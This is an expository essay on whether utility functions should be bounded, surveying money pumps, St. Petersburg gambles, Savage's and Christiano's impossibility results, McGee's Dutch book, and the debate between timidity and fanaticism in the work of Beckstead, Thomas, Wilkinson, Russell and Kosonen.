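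One difficulty is that the verdict depends on how we divide up the outcomes. Suppose an unhealthy diet adds a one-in-a-million chance of each of a million diseases, and the threshold for ignoring a probability is slightly higher than that. No single disease counts, but the chance of getting at least one is about 63% if they are independent. A reader of *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* raised this case and pointed out that we should not choose what to eat based on how we sort diseases.

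The St. Petersburg ticket has the same problem. If the prize comes in an envelope of one of a thousand equally likely colours, and each colour counts as a separate outcome, the ticket's value drops from $19 to $9. Merging outcomes that the agent finds equally good doesn't solve this, because adding a different number of cents for each colour would separate them again. A better version, which Kosonen calls tail discounting, ranks the outcomes from worst to best and ignores only the extremes at either end. The colours then hardly matter, because whether a large prize is ignored depends on the total probability of doing at least that well.

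Any sharp threshold also makes behaviour change abruptly. The same reader imagined a disaster of near-infinite disutility and a person who expects to live for 80 years. The person would ignore the disaster if it struck every 80.01 years on average, but would devote their life to preventing it if it struck every 79.99 years. Phasing out the probabilities does not help much, because a large enough disutility dominates the decision even when its remaining weight is small, so the abrupt change only moves to rarer disasters.

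The other main difficulty is that the agent can lose money and get nothing in return. The von Neumann–Morgenstern condition of Independence requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a coin flip for X to the same coin flip for Y. Ignoring chances below a threshold violates this. Suppose an agent that values every dollar equally ignores chances below one in a million. Ticket A gives a 1.5 in a million chance of a billion dollars, so it is worth $1,500 to the agent. Ticket B pays a certain $100. The agent will receive ticket A if a coin lands heads, and nothing if it lands tails.

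1. Before the flip, the overall chance of the billion is 0.75 in a million, which the agent ignores. It pays $1 to change its prospective ticket from A to B.
2. If the coin lands heads, the chance of the billion with ticket A is 1.5 in a million, which counts. The agent pays another $1 to change back to A.
3. If the coin lands tails, the agent gets nothing and has lost the first dollar.

Either way it ends up $1 or $2 worse off than if it had never traded. An agent that looks ahead would refuse the first trade, but it can lose money in another way. Suppose it will get ticket B if the coin lands heads, and knows that it could then exchange B for A for free. It would make the exchange, even though that would leave it with something it now considers worthless. It therefore pays $1 now to cancel the offer, although it could have kept B for free by declining. Lin did the same when she paid to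 avoid the stranger.

Kosonen considers several ways to avoid money pumps against violations of Independence, including resolving on a plan and sticking to it, but concludes that the pumps are a difficult challenge for anyone who ignores small probabilities. Lin's defenders could blame her loss on the infinitely many possible results of her tickets. That defense isn't available for an agent with a threshold, which loses money over a coin and two tickets with finitely many outcomes.

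## What are the arguments that utility must be bounded?

Changing the prior and ignoring small probabilities both have serious drawbacks, so we might conclude that the unbounded utility function itself is the mistake. Utilities only describe preferences, so to argue for a bound, we have to show either that unbounded utility violates a condition that reasonable preferences satisfy, or that no real person has an unbounded utility function.

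### Continuity

One of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions is continuity. If you prefer C to B and B to A, then a small enough chance of C, with A otherwise, must be worse than B, and a large enough chance must be better. An agent that maximises expected utility satisfies this condition for all gambles with finitely many outcomes, even if its utility is unbounded.

Continuity can fail when a gamble has infinitely many outcomes. Let S be the St. Petersburg gamble in units of utility, and let A have utility 0 and B have utility 1. If we remove all prizes after flip n, S is worth n, like Lin's shortened game. Assume that removing prizes never improves a gamble. A chance p of S, with A otherwise, is then worth at least p × n for every n, which exceeds 1 when n is greater than 1/p. Every positive chance of S is therefore better than B, which violates continuity. Menger's construction provides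 such a gamble, over gains or losses, for every unbounded utility function.

This argument uses more than von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, because their theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes. *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* shows that the axioms barely constrain preferences over other gambles. It uses the axiom of choice to construct an agent that satisfies every axiom and can be indifferent between all single outcomes, yet still prefer a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes to any one of them. Similarly, an agent with unbounded utility could assign S a value of 5. Removing every prize after the tenth flip would then raise the value to 10, so the agent would prefer S without its largest prizes.

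The statistician Bruno de Finetti's theory requires only that a person's prices never lead to a sure loss. This leaves a similar gap, because a person can price some unbounded quantities above their mean. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane consider quantities such as the number of flips until a fair coin lands heads, which has a mean of 2. Someone could price a ticket that pays one unit per flip at 3 units, and no combination of that ticket with fairly priced bets on bounded quantities would expose them to a sure loss.

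The argument for a bound therefore needs a further condition on infinite gambles. *VNM agents* suggests that a rational agent should maximise expected utility for these gambles too, which implies a bound because S has no finite expected utility. A defender of unbounded utility can reply that this is the point in dispute. Giving up continuity does not help them much. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, drops continuity but extends the Independence condition to infinite mixtures, and proves that the resulting preferences correspond to ordered lists of bounded numbers, like Maggie's.

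### Savage's seventh postulate

In 1954 Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities from preferences between acts, where an act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. His first six postulates imply that an agent maximises expected utility when it compares acts with finitely many consequences. The seventh extends this result to acts with infinitely many.

Under Savage's seventh postulate, if you like one act at least as much as every consequence a second act might have, you should like the first act at least as much as the second. Likewise, if you like every one of those consequences at least as much as the first act, you should like the second act at least as much as the first. For example, someone who would rather keep their job than take any of the jobs an agency might assign them should not sign up with the agency. Savage applies the same rule when you already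 know that some event has occurred.

Peter Fishburn showed in 1970 that Savage's postulates imply bounded utility. We can see why by comparing two gambles on the same coin. G is the St. Petersburg gamble with prizes in units of utility. H is the same, except that it yields zero utility if the first flip lands heads.

1. If we cut G off after n flips, it is worth n, and H is then worth n − 1. Savage's postulates imply that the full gambles are at least as good as these shortened ones. So G and H are both better than every single consequence, however good.
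2. G is better than every consequence H might have, so by the seventh postulate G is at least as good as H. By the same reasoning, H is at least as good as G. The agent must be indifferent between them.
3. But G and H differ only if the first flip lands heads, and then G pays 2 units and H pays nothing. Savage's other postulates require the agent to prefer G.

With bounded utility, the contradiction disappears because some of the prizes do not exist.

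The obvious reply is to reject the seventh postulate, which forces an agent to treat any two gambles as equal if both are better than every consequence. A defender of unbounded utility will say that one such gamble can be better than another, as G is better than H. Someone who offers only finite gambles couldn't exploit an agent for rejecting the postulate, since the first six already cover those gambles. But without the seventh postulate or a substitute, the agent may not prefer the gamble with the higher expected utility when there are infinitely many possible consequences. The unbounded utility function may then not describe the agent's choices in the cases that caused the trouble.

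*Utility need not be bounded* takes Fishburn's result as evidence of a flaw in the axioms. It follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes's advice to look for the limiting process behind any infinity that causes problems. One plausible source of the flaw is Savage's assumption that the agent has preferences between all acts, including every way of assigning consequences to states. This includes G and H, whether or not anyone could perform them. The economist Peter Wakker's *Unbounded Utility for Savage's "Foundations of Statistics"* (1993) modifies the theory to allow unbounded utility. Its main condition is roughly that if you prefer an act to some finite gamble, you still prefer the act when its prizes are capped at a high enough level.

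A different objection applies to the sixth postulate, which guarantees that we can divide the possible states of the world into events as improbable as we like. The proof needs such events to obtain the probabilities ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on. The objection is that this is a claim about the world, or about what the agent believes possible, and rationality cannot require the world to be a certain way. It has limited force, because anyone who thinks a fair coin could be flipped any number of times already accepts the events the proof needs.

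### A gamble that is better than itself

Paul Christiano's results of 2022 do not mention utility functions. They concern preferences between gambles, and the first one shows that three conditions are inconsistent:

- **Unbounded utilities:** There is a baseline outcome X₀, a better outcome X₁, and an endless series of further outcomes X₂, X₄, X₈ and so on, each more than twice as good as the one before. That is, a coin flip between X₀ and the next outcome is always better than the present outcome for certain.
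- **Dominance:** If we replace every part of a gamble with something better, the whole gamble becomes better. This holds even if the gamble has infinitely many parts.
- **Antisymmetry:** A is never both better and worse than B.

For someone who values every happy year equally, the baseline could be no extra years and the other outcomes could be 1, 3, 7, 15 years and so on. (An agent with inverse Ackermann utility would need A(1), A(3), A(7) and A(15) years, but the argument is the same.) The second column of this table lists the prizes in a gamble, and the third lists the coin flip that replaces each prize.

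| Probability | Original prize | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | nothing | nothing or 1 year |
| 1/4 | 1 year | nothing or 3 years |
| 1/8 | 3 years | nothing or 7 years |
| 1/16 | 7 years | nothing or 15 years |

Each replacement is an improvement, so by Dominance the new gamble is better than the old one. But its chance of 1 year is half of ½, or ¼. Its chance of 3 years is half of ¼, or ⅛, and so on down the table. Its chance of nothing is ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16 + …, which is ½. These are the probabilities we started with, so the gamble is better than itself. In general notation, the original gamble is

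½X₀ + ¼X₁ + ⅛X₂ + 1/16 X₄ + …,

where each fraction is the probability of the outcome next to it.

Christiano acknowledges that his argument is very similar to Beckstead and Thomas's argument against recklessness, but his does not assume transitivity or that the agent can compare every pair of gambles. It also works if the outcomes improve by only 0.00001% at each stage, as in the Lifespan Dilemma, instead of doubling in value.

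The proof only regroups probabilities. These are never negative and add up to 1, so their order doesn't affect the sum. One reader suspected an invalid step because rearranging the terms of an infinite sum can change its value, which would be a problem if the proof added up utilities.

Most critics reject Dominance for infinite mixtures. One option is to treat all infinitely good gambles as equal, or to refuse to compare them. Christiano finds this unsatisfying because someone who already faces such a gamble would then see no gain in a guaranteed extra dollar, or in doubling the probability of every good outcome. One reader asked why anyone with infinite expected money should care about another dollar. Another proposed a weaker principle, stochastic dominance, on which a gamble is better if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching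 some. This principle depends only on the final probabilities, so it does not imply that a gamble is better than itself.

Another objection was that many theories give strange results for St. Petersburg gambles, so a strange result there is weak evidence against any one of them. On this view, Dominance and the Sure Thing Principle work well for ordinary gambles, and we should restrict them when a gamble is better than every outcome it might have. Christiano replied that such gambles are not a remote special case for someone who values every life equally. He had become unhappy with unbounded utilities when he tried to estimate the value of faster technological progress and found no sensible way to get a coherent answer.

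Nate Soares objected that the list omitted an assumption, namely that any infinite mixture of gambles is itself a gamble about which the agent has preferences. Christiano replied that he had assumed this from the start, since his theorems concern preferences over all probability distributions, and Soares accepted the correction. But the assumption can still be disputed, and someone who restricts the set of gambles can keep both Dominance and unbounded utility.

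### Good and bad outcomes together

Christiano's second result adds outcomes that are arbitrarily bad. Suppose that a coin determines how many happy years you gain, or how many equally miserable years you suffer:

| First head on flip | Probability | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −3 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +7 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −15 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +31 |

Each result is more than twice as important as the one before, and has the opposite sign. We can first group the flips in pairs (1 and 2, 3 and 4, and so on). If the first head comes on flip 1 or 2, there is a ⅔ chance of +1 and a ⅓ chance of −3, which averages −⅓. If it comes on flip 3 or 4, the average is ⅔ × 7 − ⅓ × 15, which is also −⅓. Every later pair gives the same average, so the whole gamble is a mixture of gambles that are all worse than nothing.

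We can instead set flip 1 aside and pair flip 2 with flip 3, flip 4 with flip 5, and so on. Flip 1 gives +1. The first pair averages ⅔ × (−3) + ⅓ × 7 = +⅓, and each later pair also averages +⅓. The same gamble is now a mixture of gambles that are all better than nothing.

The argument needs only a weak form of Dominance: if every gamble in a mixture is better than some fixed outcome, the mixture is also better than that outcome, and likewise for worse. The agent would then have to consider this gamble both better and worse than nothing. Allowing arbitrarily bad outcomes but not arbitrarily good ones, or the reverse, would avoid the contradiction, but it is hard to see why value should be bounded on only one side.

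Christiano later became more sympathetic to rejecting even this weak principle, so he added a version based on indifference. If the payoffs are +1, −2, +4, −8 years and so on, each pair in the first grouping is as good as nothing. In the second grouping, everything after flip 1 is as good as nothing, but flip 1 gives a ½ chance of an extra year. So the gamble is both as good as nothing and better than nothing, unless a mixture of parts that are each as good as nothing can differ in value from nothing.

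### What the follow-up strengthens

The first result is not a problem for someone who treats all infinitely good gambles as equal, because they have already rejected Dominance. In a follow-up post, Christiano replaces Dominance with the weaker assumption that replacing each part of a gamble with something at least as good cannot make the whole worse. He also assumes transitivity and intermediate mixtures, the condition that if one gamble is better than another, a chance of the better one is worse than getting it for certain.

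The proof uses a gamble L that gives nothing with probability 1/3, 1 year with probability 2/9, 3 years with probability 4/27, and so on, with each prize ⅔ as likely as the one before.

1. Replace the prize of 1 year with nothing. This cannot improve L.
2. Pair each remaining prize with an equal probability of nothing, and replace each pair with the next smaller prize for certain. For example, a coin flip between nothing and 3 years becomes 1 year. The coin flip was always better, so this cannot be an improvement either.
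3. Call the result M. It gives 1 year with probability 8/27, 3 years with probability 16/81, and so on, so each prize is 4/3 as likely as in L.

L is therefore the same as a ¾ chance of M and a ¼ chance of nothing. No step from L to M improved the gamble, so a ¾ chance of M is at least as good as M for certain. M is better than nothing, so this violates intermediate mixtures. A person who treats all infinitely good gambles as equal must accept the violation, and would also see no difference between M and a one-in-a-million chance of M.

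The follow-up also strengthens the result about good and bad outcomes. Christiano changes the years to +1, −2, +7, −14, +31 and so on. In the first grouping, every pair averages exactly 0, and in the second, every part averages exactly 1. If a mixture of parts no better than X is no better than X, and a mixture of parts no worse than X is no worse than X, then the gamble is worth at most 0 and at least 1. By transitivity, getting nothing is then at least as good as getting a happy year. A defender of unbounded utility who accepts all these gambles must say that a mixture of gambles can fail to be at least as good as a happy year even when each gamble in it is. Christiano thinks that numbers attached to such preferences should no longer be called utilities.

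### McGee's Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone accepts one by one and that together guarantee a loss. In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee argued that anyone with unbounded utility is vulnerable to one. Neel Krishnaswami, who raised the argument in an online discussion of utility, says it assumes an agent that has unbounded utility and gives positive probability to each of infinitely many possible states of the world.

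Eliezer Yudkowsky sets out the bets in *Trust in Bayes*, a reply to McGee. A fair coin is flipped until it lands tails, and the stakes are in units of utility:

| Bet | Loses | Wins | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 if the first tail is on flip 1 | 3 if it is on flip 2 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 4 if it is on flip 2 | 9 if it is on flip 3 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 10 if it is on flip 3 | 21 if it is on flip 4 | 0.0625 |
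| 4 | 22 if it is on flip 4 | 45 if it is on flip 5 | 0.03125 |

Every bet is favourable, but someone who takes them all always loses exactly 1 unit. If the first tail is on flip 1, they lose 1. If it is on flip 2, they win 3 and lose 4. If it is on flip 3, they win 9 and lose 10, and so on. They lose even though the expected gains in the last column add up to 0.5.

A bound on utility prevents this. Wherever the first tail comes, at most two bets have any effect, so taking the first N bets gives the same result as taking them all, provided N is large enough. If utility is bounded, the expected utility of the first N bets therefore approaches that of the whole set as N grows. If each extra bet raised expected utility, the whole set would be better than no bets, so it couldn't be a certain loss. With unbounded utility, the expected utility of the first N bets may not approach that of the whole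 set, because the results they leave out, though rare, can be large enough to keep the two apart.

Arntzenius and colleagues reply that an agent who finds each bet favourable does not have to accept them all. Inferring that the agent should accept them all is valid for finitely many bets but not for infinitely many, as with the pieces of Satan's apple. The agent should compare whole sets of bets. Taking any finite number of bets is better than taking none, but taking all of them is worse than taking none. Some sets have no expected value. For example, if the agent takes only the odd-numbered bets, the terms of the sum alternate in sign and approach 1.5 in size, so the sum does not converge. No finite set that starts with bet 1 is the best of its kind, because another is always better.

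Yudkowsky makes the same point by changing the stakes. In his version, the first bet risks 1 to win 6, the second risks 6 to win 20, and the third risks 20 to win 56, on the same flips as before. The first N bets are now worth N units, so choosing how many to take is the same as playing Armstrong's naming game. The agent can stop after a million bets with a large expected gain, and someone who can offer only finitely many bets cannot carry out the Dutch book.

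Krishnaswami objected that this gives up the purpose of expected utility, which is to let an agent evaluate choices separately and still do well overall. Yudkowsky answered that a bound would not always restore that. Someone with bounded utility can still trade 0.5 units today for 0.75 tomorrow, then for 0.875 the day after, and so on, without ever collecting anything. He is right, but his case differs from McGee's, where the result of taking every bet is the limit of the results of taking more and more of them, so a bound is enough to prevent the loss. Yudkowsky's case resembles the EverBetter Wine, and preventing the loss there requires a further condition, such as giving less weight to later rewards.

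Arntzenius and colleagues also try to recreate the puzzle without unbounded utility. Suppose the stakes are in dollars, and each bet is split among enough people that each risks only $1. Four people would share the second bet, each standing to win $2.25. Each share is a good bet even for someone with bounded utility, yet the whole group, across all the bets, is certain to lose $1. They conclude that the puzzle has little to do with unbounded utility. The example shows that infinitely many people can be certain to lose collectively, but no individual among them faces a certain loss, as McGee's single agent does.

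The reply that nobody has to accept infinitely many bets is convincing against McGee's argument. But as Russell and Isaacs point out, it doesn't work against Lin's money pump, which needs only two choices.

### Finite brains and a finite universe

Another argument starts from the brain, which is finite and whose reward signals presumably have a maximum strength. Some people infer that human utility must be bounded, and that a belief in unbounded utility requires the brain to contain something like infinite numbers.

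The last step is mistaken because unbounded utility need not be infinite. A finite device can represent an unbounded function by storing a rule, such as a computer program of a few lines, even if no actual computer could work out all the function's values. "Every further happy year adds as much as the last" is one such rule, and someone who follows it can tell that 3↑↑↑↑3 years are better than 3↑↑↑3 without being able to write out either number. The strength of a reward signal is a separate matter, since a person can judge one outcome to be a thousand times as good as another without feeling a thousand times as much pleasure at the thought of it.

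A finite brain can distinguish only finitely many outcomes, so all the choices a person could ever make are compatible with both a bounded and an unbounded utility function. The bounded function could match the unbounded one up to the largest number the person could name, and stay constant after that. The fact that brains are finite therefore doesn't settle which function describes the person's preferences. A bound that high would also do little to limit the risks the person would take, because someone who could name the busy beaver number BB(k) would still find nearly any long shot attractive if the prize was large enough.

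The same applies to the universe if the part we can affect can hold only a limited amount of information. That part can then develop in only finitely many ways, and one of them must be best. Christiano's proofs would not apply, because they require an infinite sequence of outcomes. But an agent can rely on this argument only if it is certain of the physics. If it gives any probability to a universe without such limits, it still needs preferences about what might happen there.

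As in the Lifespan Dilemma, how much a bound changes an agent's behaviour depends on how large the bound is relative to the value of ordinary goods. Suppose a mugger asks for five dollars and promises an outcome with utility close to the bound, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that he will deliver it. The agent will refuse if five dollars are worth a billionth of its utility range, but will pay if they are worth only one part in 10⁵⁰.

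## What are the arguments against a bound?

A bound on utility obliges an agent to turn down some offers that look excellent. Suppose that saving n lives has a utility of

U(n) = n/(n + 10¹⁰).

Every extra life raises this number, but it never reaches 1. A trillion lives have a utility of 0.9901, and ten trillion have a utility of 0.9990. Suppose the agent must choose between a chance p of saving a trillion lives and a 1% smaller chance, 0.99p, of saving ten trillion. The first option is worth 0.9901p and the second 0.9890p, so the agent gives up nine trillion extra lives to avoid a small loss of probability. The agent would still choose the first option if the second saved even more lives, because a 0.99p chance of saving any number of lives is worth less than 0.9900p.

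This is timidity, the option that bounded agents take in the three-way choice that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

### One life against 10²³

Beckstead and Thomas describe a series of options in which no outcome gets worse by more than one life from one option to the next. The series is their reply to a possible defense of the agent, that even a 1% smaller chance of saving a trillion lives is a serious loss. In the original option, a raffle has a 10% chance of producing a golden ticket, which triggers a mechanism that saves 1,000 lives. In option 1 the mechanism saves 10,000 lives, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. In option 2 it saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each option seems clearly better than the one before. By option 1,000 the mechanism saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives, or none if it fails.

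Someone who approves of every step must prefer a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives to a 10% chance of saving 1,000. The same method works from any starting number, so a timid agent has to reject a step somewhere. With the utility function above, the agent rejects step 20. That step raises the number of lives saved from 10²² to 10²³, which adds about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ to expected utility. But it also reduces the number saved in a failure, which has a probability of 1 in 1,000, from 981 to 980. This lowers expected utility by about 10⁻¹³, which is more than the gain.

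Middling probabilities lead to equally odd choices. In Beckstead and Thomas' example, a coin flip gives someone 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads, which takes them almost to the upper bound, and an hour of misery on tails. They could have 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads instead, in exchange for a second hour of misery on tails. They decline, because the extra years add less utility than the extra hour takes away. A lower bound has the reverse effect. In a case Kosonen describes, a very large number of people will have unhappy lives if a coin lands heads, and one person will get a lollipop if it lands tails. An agent already close to its lower bound would accept vastly more unhappy lives on heads to get a second lollipop on tails.

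### People in distant galaxies

So far n has counted only the lives that the agent saves. If utility depends on all the happy lives in the universe, the agent also has to consider people it cannot affect. Suppose it can choose between saving 10 billion lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving 100 billion. If nobody else exists, the certain option has an expected utility of 0.50 and the gamble 0.45. If a trillion happy people live in a distant galaxy, the agent starts with a utility of 0.9901, and the gamble adds about 4.6 times as much expected utility as the certain option. So the agent should find out about the distant galaxy before deciding whom to help here.

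Beckstead and Thomas find this deeply implausible. They argue that greatly improving the lives of the billion or so people in extreme poverty would not become trivial just because many good things had happened long ago or were happening in other galaxies.

They also show that timidity is enough to cause the problem, even without a bound. In the following table, the agent chooses between X and Y, and the last row happens whichever it chooses. N can be any number.

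| Probability | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved here by X | N | 0 | 0 |
| Lives saved here by Y | 0 | a trillion | 0 |
| Happy lives far away | a trillion | 0 | 0 |

If we ignore the last row, X is obviously better when N is large, since it is a hundred times as likely to succeed. But if we include it, Y gives a 50.5% chance of a trillion lives, and the utility function above values this at exactly 0.5. X gives a 50% chance of a trillion plus N, which is always worth less than 0.5. The agent chooses Y, however many people X would save. (The numbers are mine, but the arrangement is theirs.)

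An agent could keep the distant people from affecting its decision by applying the bound only to the difference its own choice makes. But the value of a rescue would then depend on how we divide it into choices. Ten separate decisions that each save 10 billion lives would score 0.5 each, or 5 in total, while one decision that saves all 100 billion would score 0.91.

### Long shots remain

An agent with bounded utility can still chase tiny probabilities, although people often want a bound to prevent this. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians report a long and happy past but cannot rule out a conspiracy to hide a terrible one. Suppose the recorded past contains 10¹⁸ happy lives, and the chance that it really contained almost none is one in a million. The agent can choose a plan that adds 10 billion happy lives if the records are true, or one that adds 1,000 if they are false.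 With the same utility function, the second plan has about a thousand times as much expected utility, because the first adds almost nothing to a world so close to the bound. The agent therefore chooses the second plan, even though it has only a one in a million chance of adding any lives.

Tarsney (2023) argues in *Against Anti-Fanaticism* that no consistent view can avoid long shots altogether. His premises are that preferences are never circular, that a minimal dominance principle holds, and that any outcome could be better or worse. A summary of Tarsney's paper describes the proof as a series of choices between improving every outcome and moving a little probability to an astronomically better one. Someone who always prefers to improve every outcome can end up with a gamble they consider worse than the one they started with. An agent with bounded utility avoids this circularity by sometimes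 taking the long shot, when its utility is so near the bound that improving every outcome adds almost nothing.

### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Most people who defend long shots do so because expected value requires it. *In defence of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) argues for them from weaker premises. In its opening case, a donor can spend $2,000 either on bednets that will certainly prevent a death from malaria or on research with a tiny chance of letting infinitely many blissful lives run on an exotic form of matter in the far future.

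Choosing the research seems absurd, but he thinks intuitions about small probabilities deserve little trust. In the experiments he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk, and mock jurors gave fingerprint evidence the same weight whether its chance of a false match was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. These results show that people neglect small chances they should take seriously, but not what the right attitude to a chance of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ would be.

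One of Wilkinson's arguments is that if saving two lives with probability 0.9 is better than saving one for certain, then saving two trillion with probability 0.9 should be better than saving a trillion for certain. Our bounded agent takes the first gamble but refuses the second, which it values at about 0.896, compared with 0.990 for the certain trillion. Wilkinson accepts that such a change would be reasonable for dollars or apples, since a hundredth apple is less useful than the first. He denies that it is reasonable for moral value, because the trillionth person's life matters as much as anyone's. This argument assumes that the value of a world is the total value of the lives in it, so it has less force against someone who wants a bound on the value of their own years of life.

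### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Philosophers have long objected that if we should maximise average well-being, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their happiness affects whether the child will raise the average. Wilkinson extends the objection to choices under risk. Under the principle he calls Background Independence, adding the same fixed amount of value to every outcome of two options should not change which is better. The bounded agent in the previous examples violates this principle. The trillion happy people would have changed its decision in the same way if they had lived in ancient Egypt instead of a distant galaxy.

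The objection also applies to unbounded functions that grow slowly. An agent whose utility is the logarithm of the number of lives switches from the certain 10 billion to the gamble once it learns about the other trillion people. The inverse-googological functions have the same problem, because extra lives in the past can bring the total close to the next jump in utility. So the argument favours valuing every life equally.

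It also doesn't apply to some functions with an upper bound. If U(n) = 1 − 2^(−n/10¹⁰), adding b lives to every outcome multiplies all differences in utility by the same number, which doesn't change the agent's choices. This agent can ignore Egyptology unless past events are correlated with its options, as in the table above. But if enough misery can make n negative, utility falls exponentially without limit as n decreases, and the agent becomes reckless in trying to avoid disasters. Only straight lines and exponential curves satisfy Background Independence, and neither is bounded in both directions.

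Someone might keep Background Independence, reject long shots and stop maximising expected utility. Wilkinson has a further argument against this position. Suppose an agent prefers saving one life for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000, and would do so whatever had happened in the past. It is uncertain how good the past was. Consider any total amount of value that the world might reach:

- The certain rescue makes the difference only if the rest of history falls short of that total by one life or less.
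- The risky rescue has a 1% chance of making the difference whenever the rest falls short by up to 1,000 lives.

If the agent's uncertainty is spread widely enough, the risky option has a better chance of reaching any given total. This happens, for example, if the probability falls by half a percent with each further life above or below the most likely value. By stochastic dominance, the agent must then prefer the risky option.

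Wilkinson now supposes that the uncertainty is all about the Indus Valley, a Bronze Age civilisation that archaeologists know less well than Egypt. The agent could spend years on research until it knew exactly how good life there had been. It already knows that it would then prefer the certain rescue, whatever it discovered, but for now it must prefer the risky one. Wilkinson calls this the Indology objection and considers it even worse than the problem about Egypt.

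An agent that maximises a bounded expected utility avoids this inconsistency because it would choose the risky rescue after some discoveries and the certain one after others, and its present choice reflects an average over the possible discoveries. But then whom it should rescue today depends partly on what happened 4,000 years ago.

### Russell's reply

Russell shows that the principles behind these arguments also create problems for unbounded views. The argument about distant galaxies relies on Separability, the principle that if one option is better than another here, it remains better whatever gamble is taking place far away. He uses three gambles over numbers of happy lives. Someone flips a coin until it first lands heads, on flip k, and also flips a separate bonus coin.

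| Gamble | Bonus coin lands heads | Bonus coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2ᵏ | 2ᵏ |
| X | 1 | 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 |
| Y | 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2ᵏ⁺¹ | 2ᵏ⁺¹ |

W gives 2 lives with probability ½, 4 with probability ¼, and so on. X and Y each give one fewer life than W at each probability, so 1 with probability ½, 3 with probability ¼, and so on. Stochastic dominance implies that W is better than X and better than Y.

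Suppose W takes place both here and in a distant galaxy, with the same coin flips deciding both. Separability implies that replacing W with X here makes things worse, and that replacing W with Y in the distant galaxy makes them worse again. But X and Y together produce as many lives as two copies of W, however the coins land. So if only the number of lives matters, Separability and stochastic dominance contradict each other.

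An agent can keep both principles by caring where people live. In Russell's model, the values of the nearby and distant parts of the world each have their own bound, and total utility is their sum. Distant people then never affect which option is better here, even when their fate is correlated with ours. But once the value of a distant galaxy is close to its bound, no number of additional happy people there can make up for a large loss nearby. The model also needs a fixed list of regions, since infinitely many equally important regions would make the total unbounded again.

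A bound can avoid strange dependence on distant people. Russell proves that Separability and stochastic dominance, with some modest further assumptions, rule out fanaticism. Separability limited to gambles with finitely many outcomes is consistent with stochastic dominance and can support fanaticism, provided that gains in one region can always make up for losses in another. But Russell sees no obvious reason for the limit, because the idea that distant people are irrelevant applies to every gamble.

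The Indology objection has a similar weakness. It assumes that an option cannot be better now if no possible answer to some question would make it better. Kosonen presents Russell's counterargument with two St. Petersburg gambles, one of which adds an extra life to every prize and is therefore better by stochastic dominance. But a fanatic, like Lin with her two tickets, would trade any result of the improved gamble for the ordinary gamble while it was still unresolved. The assumption then implies that the improved gamble is not better, so a fanatic must reject one of the premises of the argument for fanaticism. Russell finds neither argument persuasive and concludes that every consistent view is very strange.

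In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts that unrestricted Separability fails and proposes to apply it only when the distant gamble is statistically independent of our options. This blocks Russell's contradiction, because two copies of W that depend on the same coins are not independent. The argument about background uncertainty still works, because what happened in ancient Egypt is usually independent of our present options.

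Wilkinson's restriction rules out more than many opponents of a bound would want. Combined with stochastic dominance, it implies almost every verdict of the theory that the best option is the one with the highest expected number of lives, so it excludes a logarithmic utility function as well as every bounded one. The restriction also needs a justification. Wilkinson considers deriving it from a version of the Sure Thing Principle that covers infinitely many outcomes, but Russell and Isaacs showed that fanatics cannot accept that principle. He turns to a weaker version, for cases in which each possible answer leaves the agent comparing the same two options with only a constant added to both. Limiting the principle this way seems to me more natural than limiting it by the number of outcomes, but someone who prefers a bounded function has little reason to accept even the weaker version.

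### Better for everyone in prospect

Ex ante Pareto is the principle that if one option is at least as good in prospect as another for everyone, and better for someone, then it is better overall. Kosonen shows that a bound on social utility conflicts with this principle if the value of a world depends on total well-being.

A bounded agent applies the utility function from the start of this section to total well-being and must choose between two options for a trillion people. The first gives each person one unit of well-being for certain. The second flips a single coin for everyone, giving each person three units on heads and none on tails. If each person cares only about their own expected well-being, they all prefer the coin flip, which gives them 1.5 units on average. But society's expected utility is 0.990 for the certain option and about 0.498 for the coin flip, so the agent imposes the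 option that everyone considers worse.

Kosonen finds violations of ex ante Pareto even when people are cautious about their own well-being, so the case doesn't depend on people being indifferent to risk. Harsanyi's theorem explains why the conflict between ex ante Pareto and a bound is hard to avoid. Applied to people instead of theories of value, it implies that social utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities if everyone maximises expected utility and society respects ex ante Pareto. If everyone has the same weight, each additional happy person adds the same amount, and the sum exceeds any bound when the population is large enough.

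Unbounded views do not always satisfy ex ante Pareto either. Suppose Russell's gambles determine how many happy years two people will live. Each would rather have W than X or Y, but giving one person X and the other Y produces the same total as giving both W, however the coins land. Someone who cares only about the total must be indifferent between these options, even though both people prefer W. This conflict requires individual lives of unlimited value, whereas a bound on social utility causes conflicts even when nobody can have more than three units. Kosonen also notes that ignoring small probabilities violates ex ante Pareto, so the principle gives no reason to prefer that approach to a bound.

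### Is the utility function up for grabs?

Yudkowsky rejects the demand for a bound on the grounds that people should not change their utility function to suit a decision theory. Decision theory is supposed to help people get what they value. If a theory fails when someone values life without limit, they should replace the theory.

Christiano answers that preferences must still fit some workable rule for choosing between gambles. Replacing expected utility with another rule does not avoid his impossibility results. A person whose preferences imply that a gamble is better than itself has no utility function to preserve.

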